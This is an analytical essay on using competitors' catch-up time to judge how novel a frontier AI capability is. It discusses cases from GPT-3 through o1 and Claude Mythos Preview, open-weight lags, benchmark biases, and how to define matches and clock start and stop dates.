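# Using competitor catch-up time to estimate how novel a frontier AI capability is

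## Why rivals' speed might show how new a capability is

Catch-up time, or lag, is the time between one AI developer first reaching a defined level of capability and a rival reaching the same level. When a developer announces a model that can do what no other model can, it seldom explains how it achieved this. Outsiders have to judge whether the result rests on a secret method, more computing power, or an idea that others will soon copy. They use lag as a clue because the date on which a rival matches the result is more or less public.

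One useful example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

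Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations for the jump in capability with Mythos. The jump might be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up on tests where it had trailed. Anthropic might have increased its computing power by an unusual amount (Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large). Its models might have begun to learn general skills at long tasks, in which case the fast progress would continue. Or AI assistance might have sped up all of Anthropic's research. Todd leans towards the fluke and computing power explanations, but cannot rule out any of the four.

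OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived in the same month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, though a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. Anthropic had been alone at that level for only weeks. Whether that short lead makes the original achievement less new depends on what goes into such a model and on what "new" means.

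### What goes into a frontier model

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents, while the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The second stage, post-training, consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to good results. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

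Post-training alone can make a model much more capable, so a jump in capability need not mean a bigger model. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to a summary of Kaplan's data in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced that its GLM-5.3 had the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

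Both stages use compute (time on specialised chips) and data, and both depend on algorithms, the methods for turning compute and data into capability. People use the word "algorithms" loosely. The research organisation Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be better data.

The frontier is the highest level of capability any model has reached at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, so a 3x gain means getting the same result with a third of the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied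 by algorithmic efficiency. An algorithmic secret is a method, data recipe or piece of engineering know-how that rivals don't know and that raises efficiency or makes a capability possible at all. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

A test score reflects the product of training compute and the efficiency of the training methods, so an outsider can't work out either factor from the score alone. Suppose one developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and ordinary methods, and another uses a quarter as much compute and methods four times as efficient. Their effective compute is the same, so their models should do about equally well on any test.

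Developers could clear this up by publishing their training compute, but most keep it secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic made an exception in December 2026, and outsiders' estimates turned out to be too high. Most Claude models of that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

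### Three things "novel" can mean

A capability can be novel because somebody had a new idea. The standard example is OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning model", which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method, one of the most important ideas in recent AI, about two weeks after o1 was announced.

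A capability can also be novel because the developer knows things its rivals do not, even if none of them is a striking idea. This might be a better mix of training data, a fix for some instability in large training runs, or a long list of experiments that failed. There is direct evidence that companies believe they have such know-how. The evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This shows that Anthropic thinks it has something worth hiding, but not how much the hidden material is worth in months or in compute.

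A capability can also be novel only because no other developer could afford the chips to build it, even though the method was widely known. This may be the usual situation at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" and attributed 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute.

The last two senses overlap because gaining know-how takes compute. Researchers find out which of their ideas work by running experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. A developer with ten times the research compute and the same staff would then make progress about 2.8 times as fast (10 to the power 0.45). The exponents are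 rough, but it is hard to dispute that more research compute speeds up progress. A developer with more chips will therefore tend to accumulate more secrets as well, so outsiders who attribute its lead to "secrets" and those who attribute it to "scale" are partly describing the same advantage.

### What a fast or slow match suggests

On a simple reading, the time rivals take to match a capability shows how much about it was secret. If they already know how to do it, or can work it out from the announcement, they will match it about as fast as they can train a model. If they take much longer, they probably had to discover something first.

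Rivals' speed is some evidence of how new a capability is, but it can mislead in both directions. A brilliant idea can be easy to copy. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a scientific landmark, yet a small academic team came fairly close to it within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of its design. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, the academics' system scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one team has shown that something is possible, others put real effort into it.

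Conversely, a rival may be unable to use a well-known recipe because it lacks chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even with all of Anthropic's methods, those two companies could not have repeated its largest training runs. Some of the methods would not have helped them much anyway, because certain algorithms give large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design improves efficiency by 1.1x in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4x in one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

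GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview so quickly that OpenAI almost certainly started work on it before Anthropic's announcement, since Epoch AI estimates that a new training run takes roughly three months. That is good evidence that finishing the 32-step attack did not require a secret that only Anthropic held. It is not evidence that the methods were ordinary, since both companies may have found the same clever technique. Nor does it rule out that both got the result simply by using more compute.

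Rivals with less compute were slower. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber tests when it came out in June 2026, got only as far through the same attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Judging novelty by catch-up time alone would therefore suggest that Mythos Preview relied on no secret if the rival is OpenAI, but on a considerable one if the rival is Z.ai.

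Any lag, then, has several possible explanations, and more than one usually applies:

- The rival is short of compute. It may then have to wait for more chips, or for better methods to bring the cost down, and the cost does come down quickly. The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year by the estimate in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16 to 60 times a year for levels that some model has already reached.
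- The rival lacks know-how. This is the only explanation that the simple inference allows for.
- The rival is nearly there, or there already, and has not finished training or has not released the model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Leaders wait too. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December, the last of them well ahead of its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).
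- The rival is not trying. Some developers may prefer to be cheap. At list prices, one long run of AISI's attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. A company that sells at the lower price may not much mind being late.
- The leader's own model is helping the rival. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. Distillation shortens the lag, so a fast match can conceal a secret that was real and that the rival still does not know.

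A developer that begins its training run some months after the leader gets a smaller advantage of the same kind, because it can use research published in the meantime. *Things that confuse me about the current AI market* gives this as part of the reason latecomers' models of about GPT-4's size slightly surpassed GPT-4, and adds that this does not show that OpenAI has no valuable secrets.

A puzzle about Anthropic shows how hard it is to choose among these explanations. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for general capability, combined statistically from many benchmarks. OpenAI's models began to climb this index about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. In a November 2026 comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist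 asks why anyone should look for a new cause, when the same speed-up from reasoning training may have reached Anthropic a year or so later.

Set that beside the rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method in two weeks. Both could be true. Getting a method to work is one thing, and getting its full benefit in a large model may take far more compute, better training tasks and a good deal of practice. But then the "lag" for reasoning models is either a fortnight or more than a year, depending on which of these a person has in mind. (The evidence is thin on both sides, being one piece of hearsay and one reading of a noisy chart.)

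### Who wants the estimate

Forecasters want to know whether progress will stay fast after a jump in capability. Todd argues that if Mythos Preview came mainly from an unusually large increase in compute, Anthropic had pulled future progress forward and could not keep up the pace, so forecasters should stay close to the old trend. A new method for teaching general skills would be a reason to expect more jumps, first from Anthropic and then from other developers that worked out the method.

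For people who defend computer networks, the lag is what AISI calls "preparation time": the months in which they can use the best closed models before attackers can download something equivalent. Once that time ends, it can't be restored, because nobody can recall a model's weights after their release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses. AISI put the open-weight lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, and the October figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is 6 to 7 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. However, each of these figures comes from only one or two open-weight models and describes their cyber skills in general. To prepare for a particular new capability, defenders need to know why rivals don't have it yet. A chip shortage eases gradually and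 gives some warning, whereas a lead that depends on an idea could end as soon as one researcher shares it.

Many proposals for regulating AI act on compute, such as reporting duties for training runs above a threshold or limits on a rival country's access to chips. But developers can also raise capability through more efficient algorithms, as Barnett (2025) notes, and a compute threshold does not capture those gains. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has conceded this about his own company's models, warning that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable systems, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, IT之家 reports. If leads rest mostly on know-how, a government that wants to preserve them would do better to focus on espionage, hiring and publication.

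Investors have twice had to make this judgement quickly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models were close to the frontier, and the main American share index fell 1.5% each time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) shows that the losses were spread differently across companies. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, which investors took to mean that frontier AI needed fewer chips than they had thought, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17%. Moonshot made no such claim and charged prices near those of its American rivals. After its release, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while Zhipu AI, which until then had the best open-weight model, lost 35%. Taboga cautions that other news was moving prices both times, including a flare-up of the war between the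 United States and Iran in July 2026. Still, the pattern fits investors who cared more about how a rival had caught up than about how quickly it had done so.

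## Deciding what counts as a match and when the clock runs

Depending on the test, rivals took anything from about ten weeks to more than 11 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Disagreements like this are mostly about definitions, so an analyst should settle the definitions before looking at any dates. Otherwise it is easy to drift towards whichever one gives the expected answer. There are five decisions to make, in this order:

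1. Which test, and which score on it, stands for the capability
2. Which rival, or class of rivals, has to reach that score
3. Which event starts the clock: the end of the leader's training run, the announcement or the public release
4. Which event stops the clock
5. How to record a capability that no rival has matched yet

### From a claim to two dates

"Can carry out the 32-step attack" is too vague to serve as a test of Claude Mythos Preview's rivals. The threshold could be one success in ten attempts, three in ten, or completing an average of 22 steps. GPT-5.5 passes if the threshold is three in ten, but not if it is six in ten, which is what the newer Mythos Preview achieved. However, ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60%.

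The kind of task used to judge a match matters as much as the score. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older, but on long simulated attacks the gap was nearly seven months. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, while its estimate for general capability that year was four months. So the test should measure something close to the capability the leader claimed.

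The choice of rival can change the answer just as much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the first publicly available closed model with a given score to the open-weight model that equals it. Open-weight models as a whole were 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on 4 November 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. A rival with as much compute as the leader is the most informative for judging novelty, because a shortage of chips can't explain its delay. Most published lags, though, are for open-weight models, whose developers usually have much less compute.

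Start dates are hard to set because a developer may have a capability for months before anyone outside knows. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. OpenAI released its o3 model 117 days after announcing it on 20 December 2024, according to Epoch AI's records.

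A hidden head start makes a lag measured from release too short. Epoch AI counts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training gives about 21 months. (That is a little too long, since DeepSeek-V2 must also have finished training some time before its own release.)

Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new. They estimate that even if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, only 114 days passed before Anthropic released the closely related Fable. If delays have shrunk from seven months to under four, lags measured from release understate the leaders' advantage by less than they used to, and a steady lag would hide a shrinking advantage. However, two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the February date is an assumption.

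The choice of start date depends on how the lag will be used. A rival can begin copying only once it learns that something is possible, so a study of copying would naturally start at the announcement. The end of training is a better start for estimating how far ahead the leader's researchers were, but outsiders rarely know that date. Network defenders care about when a capability is publicly released.

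The same kind of event should start and stop the clock. An interval from one company's announcement to a rival's release of weights includes the rival's safety testing, which has little to do with how hard the capability was to reproduce. If no rival has reached the threshold after seven months, the analyst should keep the case in the data and record the interval as "more than seven months", which statisticians call a censored interval.

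### Starting and stopping a hundred clocks

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), from the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, applies this kind of procedure to 17 benchmarks, eight with private questions and nine with public ones. On most of them, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points, starting at 5%. The clock for each threshold starts when the first closed model crosses it and stops when the first open model does.

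Suppose no model has reached 5% on a benchmark before a closed model scores 42% in March. An open model then scores 37% in July, and another scores 43% in September. The July model stops the clocks for every threshold up to 35%, after four months. The September model stops the 40% clock, after six months. The team would record one interval of four months and one of six, because it counts each pair of models only once per benchmark.

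Few benchmarks include every important model, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 checked each interval, judging whether a major model missing from the results would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the gap significantly. If so, the team dropped the data point. The team overruled some of Claude's judgements, but only to keep points that Claude had rejected. About 110 data points remained.

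Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, which makes the shared trend more believable but doesn't show which estimate of the gap is more accurate.

### Reading a lag off an index

Separate clocks keep the analyst close to the raw results, but they produce many intervals that disagree. An index such as the ECI reduces them to a single comparison. Epoch AI's statistical model behind it predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

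score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program fits all the Cs, Ds and αs at once to the available scores. This lets an analyst compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them.

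With one score per model, the analyst can plot the best closed-model score so far and the best open-model score so far as two staircases over time. The horizontal distance between them at a given score is the lag, and the vertical distance on a given day is the gap in points.

Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 put Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April, at 151.6 points. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so the lag was about five months. But Kimi K2.6's score is uncertain, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. If it had scored two points lower, its match would have been GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. The top score among closed models can stay the same for months, so a small change in an open model's score can change the measured lag by months.

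To allow for this, Epoch AI refits the index to many random resamples of the benchmark scores and treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous to the open model and gives an average lag of four months for early 2026. Requiring a strictly higher score would make the lag six months. A published lag can therefore be 50% longer under one matching rule than under another, and the rule is seldom reported in the headline.

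The index also summarizes each model in one number, so a lead in one skill can disappear in the average. Epoch AI found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than their overall scores predicted. Index lags are useful for questions about general progress, but they are not precise enough for a claim like the one about Mythos Preview.

### How long o1-preview went unmatched

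OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of its o1 reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. At least five later dates could count as the day a competitor caught up.

On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site and claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems. By DeepSeek's figures, reported in DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed*, R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% on AIME and 91.6% on MATH, while o1-preview scored 44.6% and 85.5%. But R1-Lite-Preview led on only three of six benchmarks, and nobody could yet download it.

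A week later the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview under an open licence (Willison, 2024, *QwQ*). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model appeared to match OpenAI's reasoning models in specific areas and sometimes beat them. DeepSeek published the weights of the full R1 on 20 January 2025, and the WeirdML team counts that release as a match on several thresholds across various benchmarks.

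Cloutier and colleagues use a composite of several benchmarks from the period, rescaled so that the best model scores 100. On this measure, R1 was 12.1 points short in January, and only an updated version, R1-0528, closed the gap in May. Even that version fell short on WeirdML's own tasks. The team's 2025 post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had caught up with the o1 advance after 11 months.

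| Release that stops the clock | Evidence of a match | Lag behind o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's own mathematics scores | 69 days (2.3 months) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, 27 November 2024 | Results in specific areas, reported by The Decoder | 76 days (2.5 months) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Several thresholds in the WeirdML team's 2026 study | 130 days (4.3 months) |
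| R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | Composite by Cloutier and colleagues | 258 days (8.5 months) |
| None by August 2025 | Accuracy on WeirdML's tasks | More than 11 months |

These intervals lead to quite different estimates of how novel o1-preview was. A new training run takes roughly three months. If DeepSeek needed 4.3 months to catch up, that leaves only about 1.3 months for working out the method, so missing know-how can explain little of the lag. If it needed 8.5 months, the remainder is about 5.5 months, or four times as long, though some of that may reflect missing chips instead of missing know-how. The two intervals of under three months suggest that DeepSeek and Alibaba were already working on something similar, or needed only a short run on top of a model they already had.

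The table shows that rivals quickly reached o1-preview's level in competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They took much longer on a broad average, where a model has to make up for each of its weak spots, and longest on unfamiliar programming tasks. This suggests that the basic idea was easy to reproduce but hard to apply widely. An analyst who recorded only the 4.3 months would miss that difficulty, and one who recorded only the 11 months would wrongly conclude that the idea itself had stayed secret.

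The measured lag also depends on which of the leader's models is used for comparison. OpenAI announced the full o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI's October 2025 scores put o1 at 140.6, o1-preview at 134.6 and R1-0528 at 139.6. R1-0528 fell one point short of o1, and DeepSeek-V2 counted as a match for GPT-4 with the same shortfall. If R1-0528 also counts as a match for o1, it was less than six months behind o1, but 8.5 months behind the weaker o1-preview. Both figures are correct, because R1-0528 passed o1-preview's level late and reached o1's level fairly soon after OpenAI did.

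### Which way the errors run

Public tests make rivals look closer than they are. Developers may accidentally train on the questions or write practice tasks that resemble them, and developers of open-weight models seem to do this more. In April 2026 CAISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. On a suite CAISI had committed to in advance, V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test, it scored 44% against 60%.

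Held-out questions can't explain the whole difference, because V4 Pro also trailed by 32% to 46% on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI does not list among its held-out tests. DeepSeek may have reported the subjects its model was best at.

Self-reported scores also shorten the lag when the rival reports them. In the WeirdML team's data, every threshold crossing by an open model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, relies on self-reported scores. The older data are even weaker, with about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, coming from the developers' own technical reports.

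Other errors make the lag look too long. Scores vary from run to run, so the first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Benchmark teams usually test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross early by luck.

Hosting causes a similar problem. Teams with private benchmarks often run open Chinese models through third-party companies that promise to store no data, so that their questions stay secret. A faulty set-up there can lower the scores slightly without anyone noticing. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself on cloud chips and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. AISI made no special effort to optimize the performance of the open models it tested, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

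Developers of closed models may also have access to test questions labeled "private." OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation sends the semi-private puzzles of its ARC-AGI tests to closed models through their developers' services. The WeirdML team notes that any such leak would raise the closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag.

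Models missing from the data can bias the estimated lag in either direction. Leaving out an early closed model starts the clock late and makes the lag look shorter, while leaving out an early open model stops the clock late and makes it look longer.

These errors suggest the public figure of 4 to 6 months is too low and the private figure of 8 to 10 months somewhat too high, since bad hosting and leaked questions mostly affect the private tests. The WeirdML team suspects the gap on real work is larger than either, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more business customers. An anecdote from Cloutier and colleagues fits this. Although Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their composite, they preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it.

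### Looking back and looking ahead

R1's lag of 4.3 months could apply to September 2024, when the interval began, or January 2025, when it ended. A backward-looking lag is the age of the frontier level that a rival has just matched, while a forward-looking lag is the time that today's frontier level will take to be matched.

Suppose closed models reach level A in January, level B in June and level C in December, while open models reach A in May and B in December. At the end of the year, the backward-looking lag is six months, because open models have just matched the level closed models reached in June. The forward-looking lag is the time open models will take to reach C, which is not yet known. If they reach it the following October, that lag is ten months. The six-month figure was correct in December, but using it to forecast when open models would reach C would have given June, four months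 too early.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the backward-looking lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had the same score. By this formula GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 already had a score of 60, and the 3.4 months say nothing about how long open models would need to get from 51 to 60. AISI attaches a similar warning to its cyber results: the lag behind models released up to February 2026 does not predict whether open models will repeat the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

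A backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until the next open release. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days at its release to 93 days on 3 December, although neither model in the comparison had changed. The catch-up time is still 64 days, because the other 29 passed after the release. The 93-day figure is how old the best openly available level of capability was by then, which matters to someone choosing a model but not to someone judging how hard that level was to reach.

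To judge how novel a new capability is, an analyst needs its forward-looking lag, but at first has only a censored interval, because rivals have not yet matched the capability. Leaving out such intervals makes rivals look faster than they are. Suppose closed models cross three thresholds on 1 June. By 1 December, open models have crossed one after two months and another after four, but have not crossed the third. The two finished intervals average three months, but the average for all three will be at least four, because the third has already lasted six.

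The WeirdML team avoids this error in comparisons over time by dating each interval to the open model's release, so its figure for any month covers only the gaps that closed in that month. However, a gap that hasn't closed is missing from the figures. For example, Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 closed a gap of about ten months that had not counted toward the measured lag until then. A capability that depended on a well-kept secret would take the longest to enter the data, so figures based on completed matches underrepresent the most novel leads.

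## Collecting past catch-up intervals for comparison

Whether five months is a long lag depends on how long earlier lags lasted. An analyst needs three dates for each past capability: when the leader reached it, when the first rival did, and when the first open-weight model did. These dates have to come from case studies, index scores and one-off counts, which don't all measure lags in the same way.

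### GPT-3

The most thoroughly studied case is GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, 2022) traces the development of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. The first equally good open model, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication. It was also the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried and failed to replicate it.

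Both intervals depend on how they are measured. The seven-month interval runs from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's production, but DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3's publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI published about four months later than it could have, and DeepMind about nine months later. If both had published as soon as they could, the interval between publications would have been about 14 months.

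The 23-month interval uses a loose standard for catching up, because researchers had to apply to Meta for OPT-175B's weights. Cottier was 90% confident that, as of mid-November 2022, no model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download. If catching up requires such a model, the interval is censored at more than 29 months.

Cottier concluded that the cost of compute slowed the spread most, followed by the difficulty of finding people who could train models of this size. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that the whole project, including failed runs and preliminary experiments, cost $49 million (with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million). Two years later, OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in all, with a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Better chips account for much of the saving.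 Data was a minor expense, at around $660,000 for the raw text.

Money and skill could partly replace each other. A developer with a total compute budget of about $10 million needed only about four people with two years' experience between them, while one with $2 million needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had.

Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the spread the most, followed by compute from sponsors and the release of free software for large training runs.

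None of this explains Gopher's lag, since DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier thinks they didn't realise how useful such models would be or how predictably making them bigger would improve them. Gopher's lag is therefore some evidence about what OpenAI knew, while OPT-175B's mostly reflects the price of compute and the shortage of skilled people.

Cottier also guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have built a model as capable as GPT-3, or discovered the scaling laws behind it (which predict how performance improves with size), after about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is close to a direct estimate of novelty, but it is one researcher's judgement.

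### GPT-4 and the record since

The Decoder reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the ECI for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was DeepSeek-V2, after about 14 months. TIME instead credited Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after about 16 months.

A short lag can mean that the leader was working on something other than new capabilities. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had spent much of the period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of more capable. The lag was short because there was little new to catch up with, not because open developers had become six times faster.

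The table lists intervals for which both dates are reasonably firm. In the ECI rows, a match means an equal or higher score or, where the table notes a tie, a slightly lower score within the margin of error.

| Level to match | Leader and date | First rival to match | First open-weight match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, overall performance | OpenAI, May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020: 7 months | OPT-175B, May 2022: 23 months | Rethink Priorities |
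| GPT-3.5 Turbo, four early benchmarks | OpenAI, March 2023 | No data | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: about 17 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-4, ECI | OpenAI, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024: 11.6 months | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024: about 14 months (tie) | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o, ECI | OpenAI, May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 1.2 months | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 2.3 months (tie) | Epoch AI |
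| o1-preview, various tests | OpenAI, September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024: 2.3 months (DeepSeek's own scores) | R1, January 2025: 4.3 months; or R1-0528, May 2025: 8.5 months | Raschka; Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5, ECI | OpenAI, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: 3.4 months | Kimi K2.6, April 2026: 8.4 months | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ECI | Google, November 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025: 0.8 months | None by 28 May 2026: more than 6.3 months | Epoch AI |
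| Claude Opus 4.5, four agent benchmarks | Anthropic, November 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025: 0.6 months | Kimi K2.6, April 2026: 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, same four benchmarks | OpenAI, December 2025 | No data | GLM-5.2, June 2026: 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Anthropic, September 2026 | No data | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026: 2.1 months | Raschka |

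The ten rows are not all independent observations. For example, Kimi K2.6 ends two of the open-weight intervals, so an unusually good or bad month at Moonshot would have changed both. The record also consists of famous models, and it leaves out skills that nobody kept testing and advances that rivals matched within a week without anyone remarking on it.

### Does the time halve with each era?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agentic, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. In their account, one closed developer jumps ahead in each era, and the others work out what it did and copy it. They claim that the time open models take to catch up with an era's first closed model halves with each new era.

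Counting from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the three intervals are about 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months. Each is close to half the one before. But three intervals give only two ratios, and each interval rests on a choice that could reasonably have gone the other way:

- **Early scaling.** On the ECI, DeepSeek-V2 had already tied with GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, two months before Llama 3.1 405B came out. That would cut the interval to 14 months or less.
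- **Reasoning.** The interval ends with the updated R1-0528. Raschka and the WeirdML team count the original R1 as a match, at 4.3 months.
- **Agentic.** The authors start this era with Claude Opus 4.5 because experts found it the first reliable agent. GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own benchmarks, and open models took six months to match it.

Other defensible choices could give 14, 8.5 and 6 months, which is a slower decline. They could also give 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, which is one large drop with no further decline.

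The benchmarks also change, with four chosen for each era, partly by personal taste. Switching was reasonable because models soon reach the top scores on any old test, but it means the first interval covers short programming exercises and school mathematics while the last covers long software and research tasks. A shorter later interval could therefore mean that open developers have become faster or that the newer skills are easier to copy.

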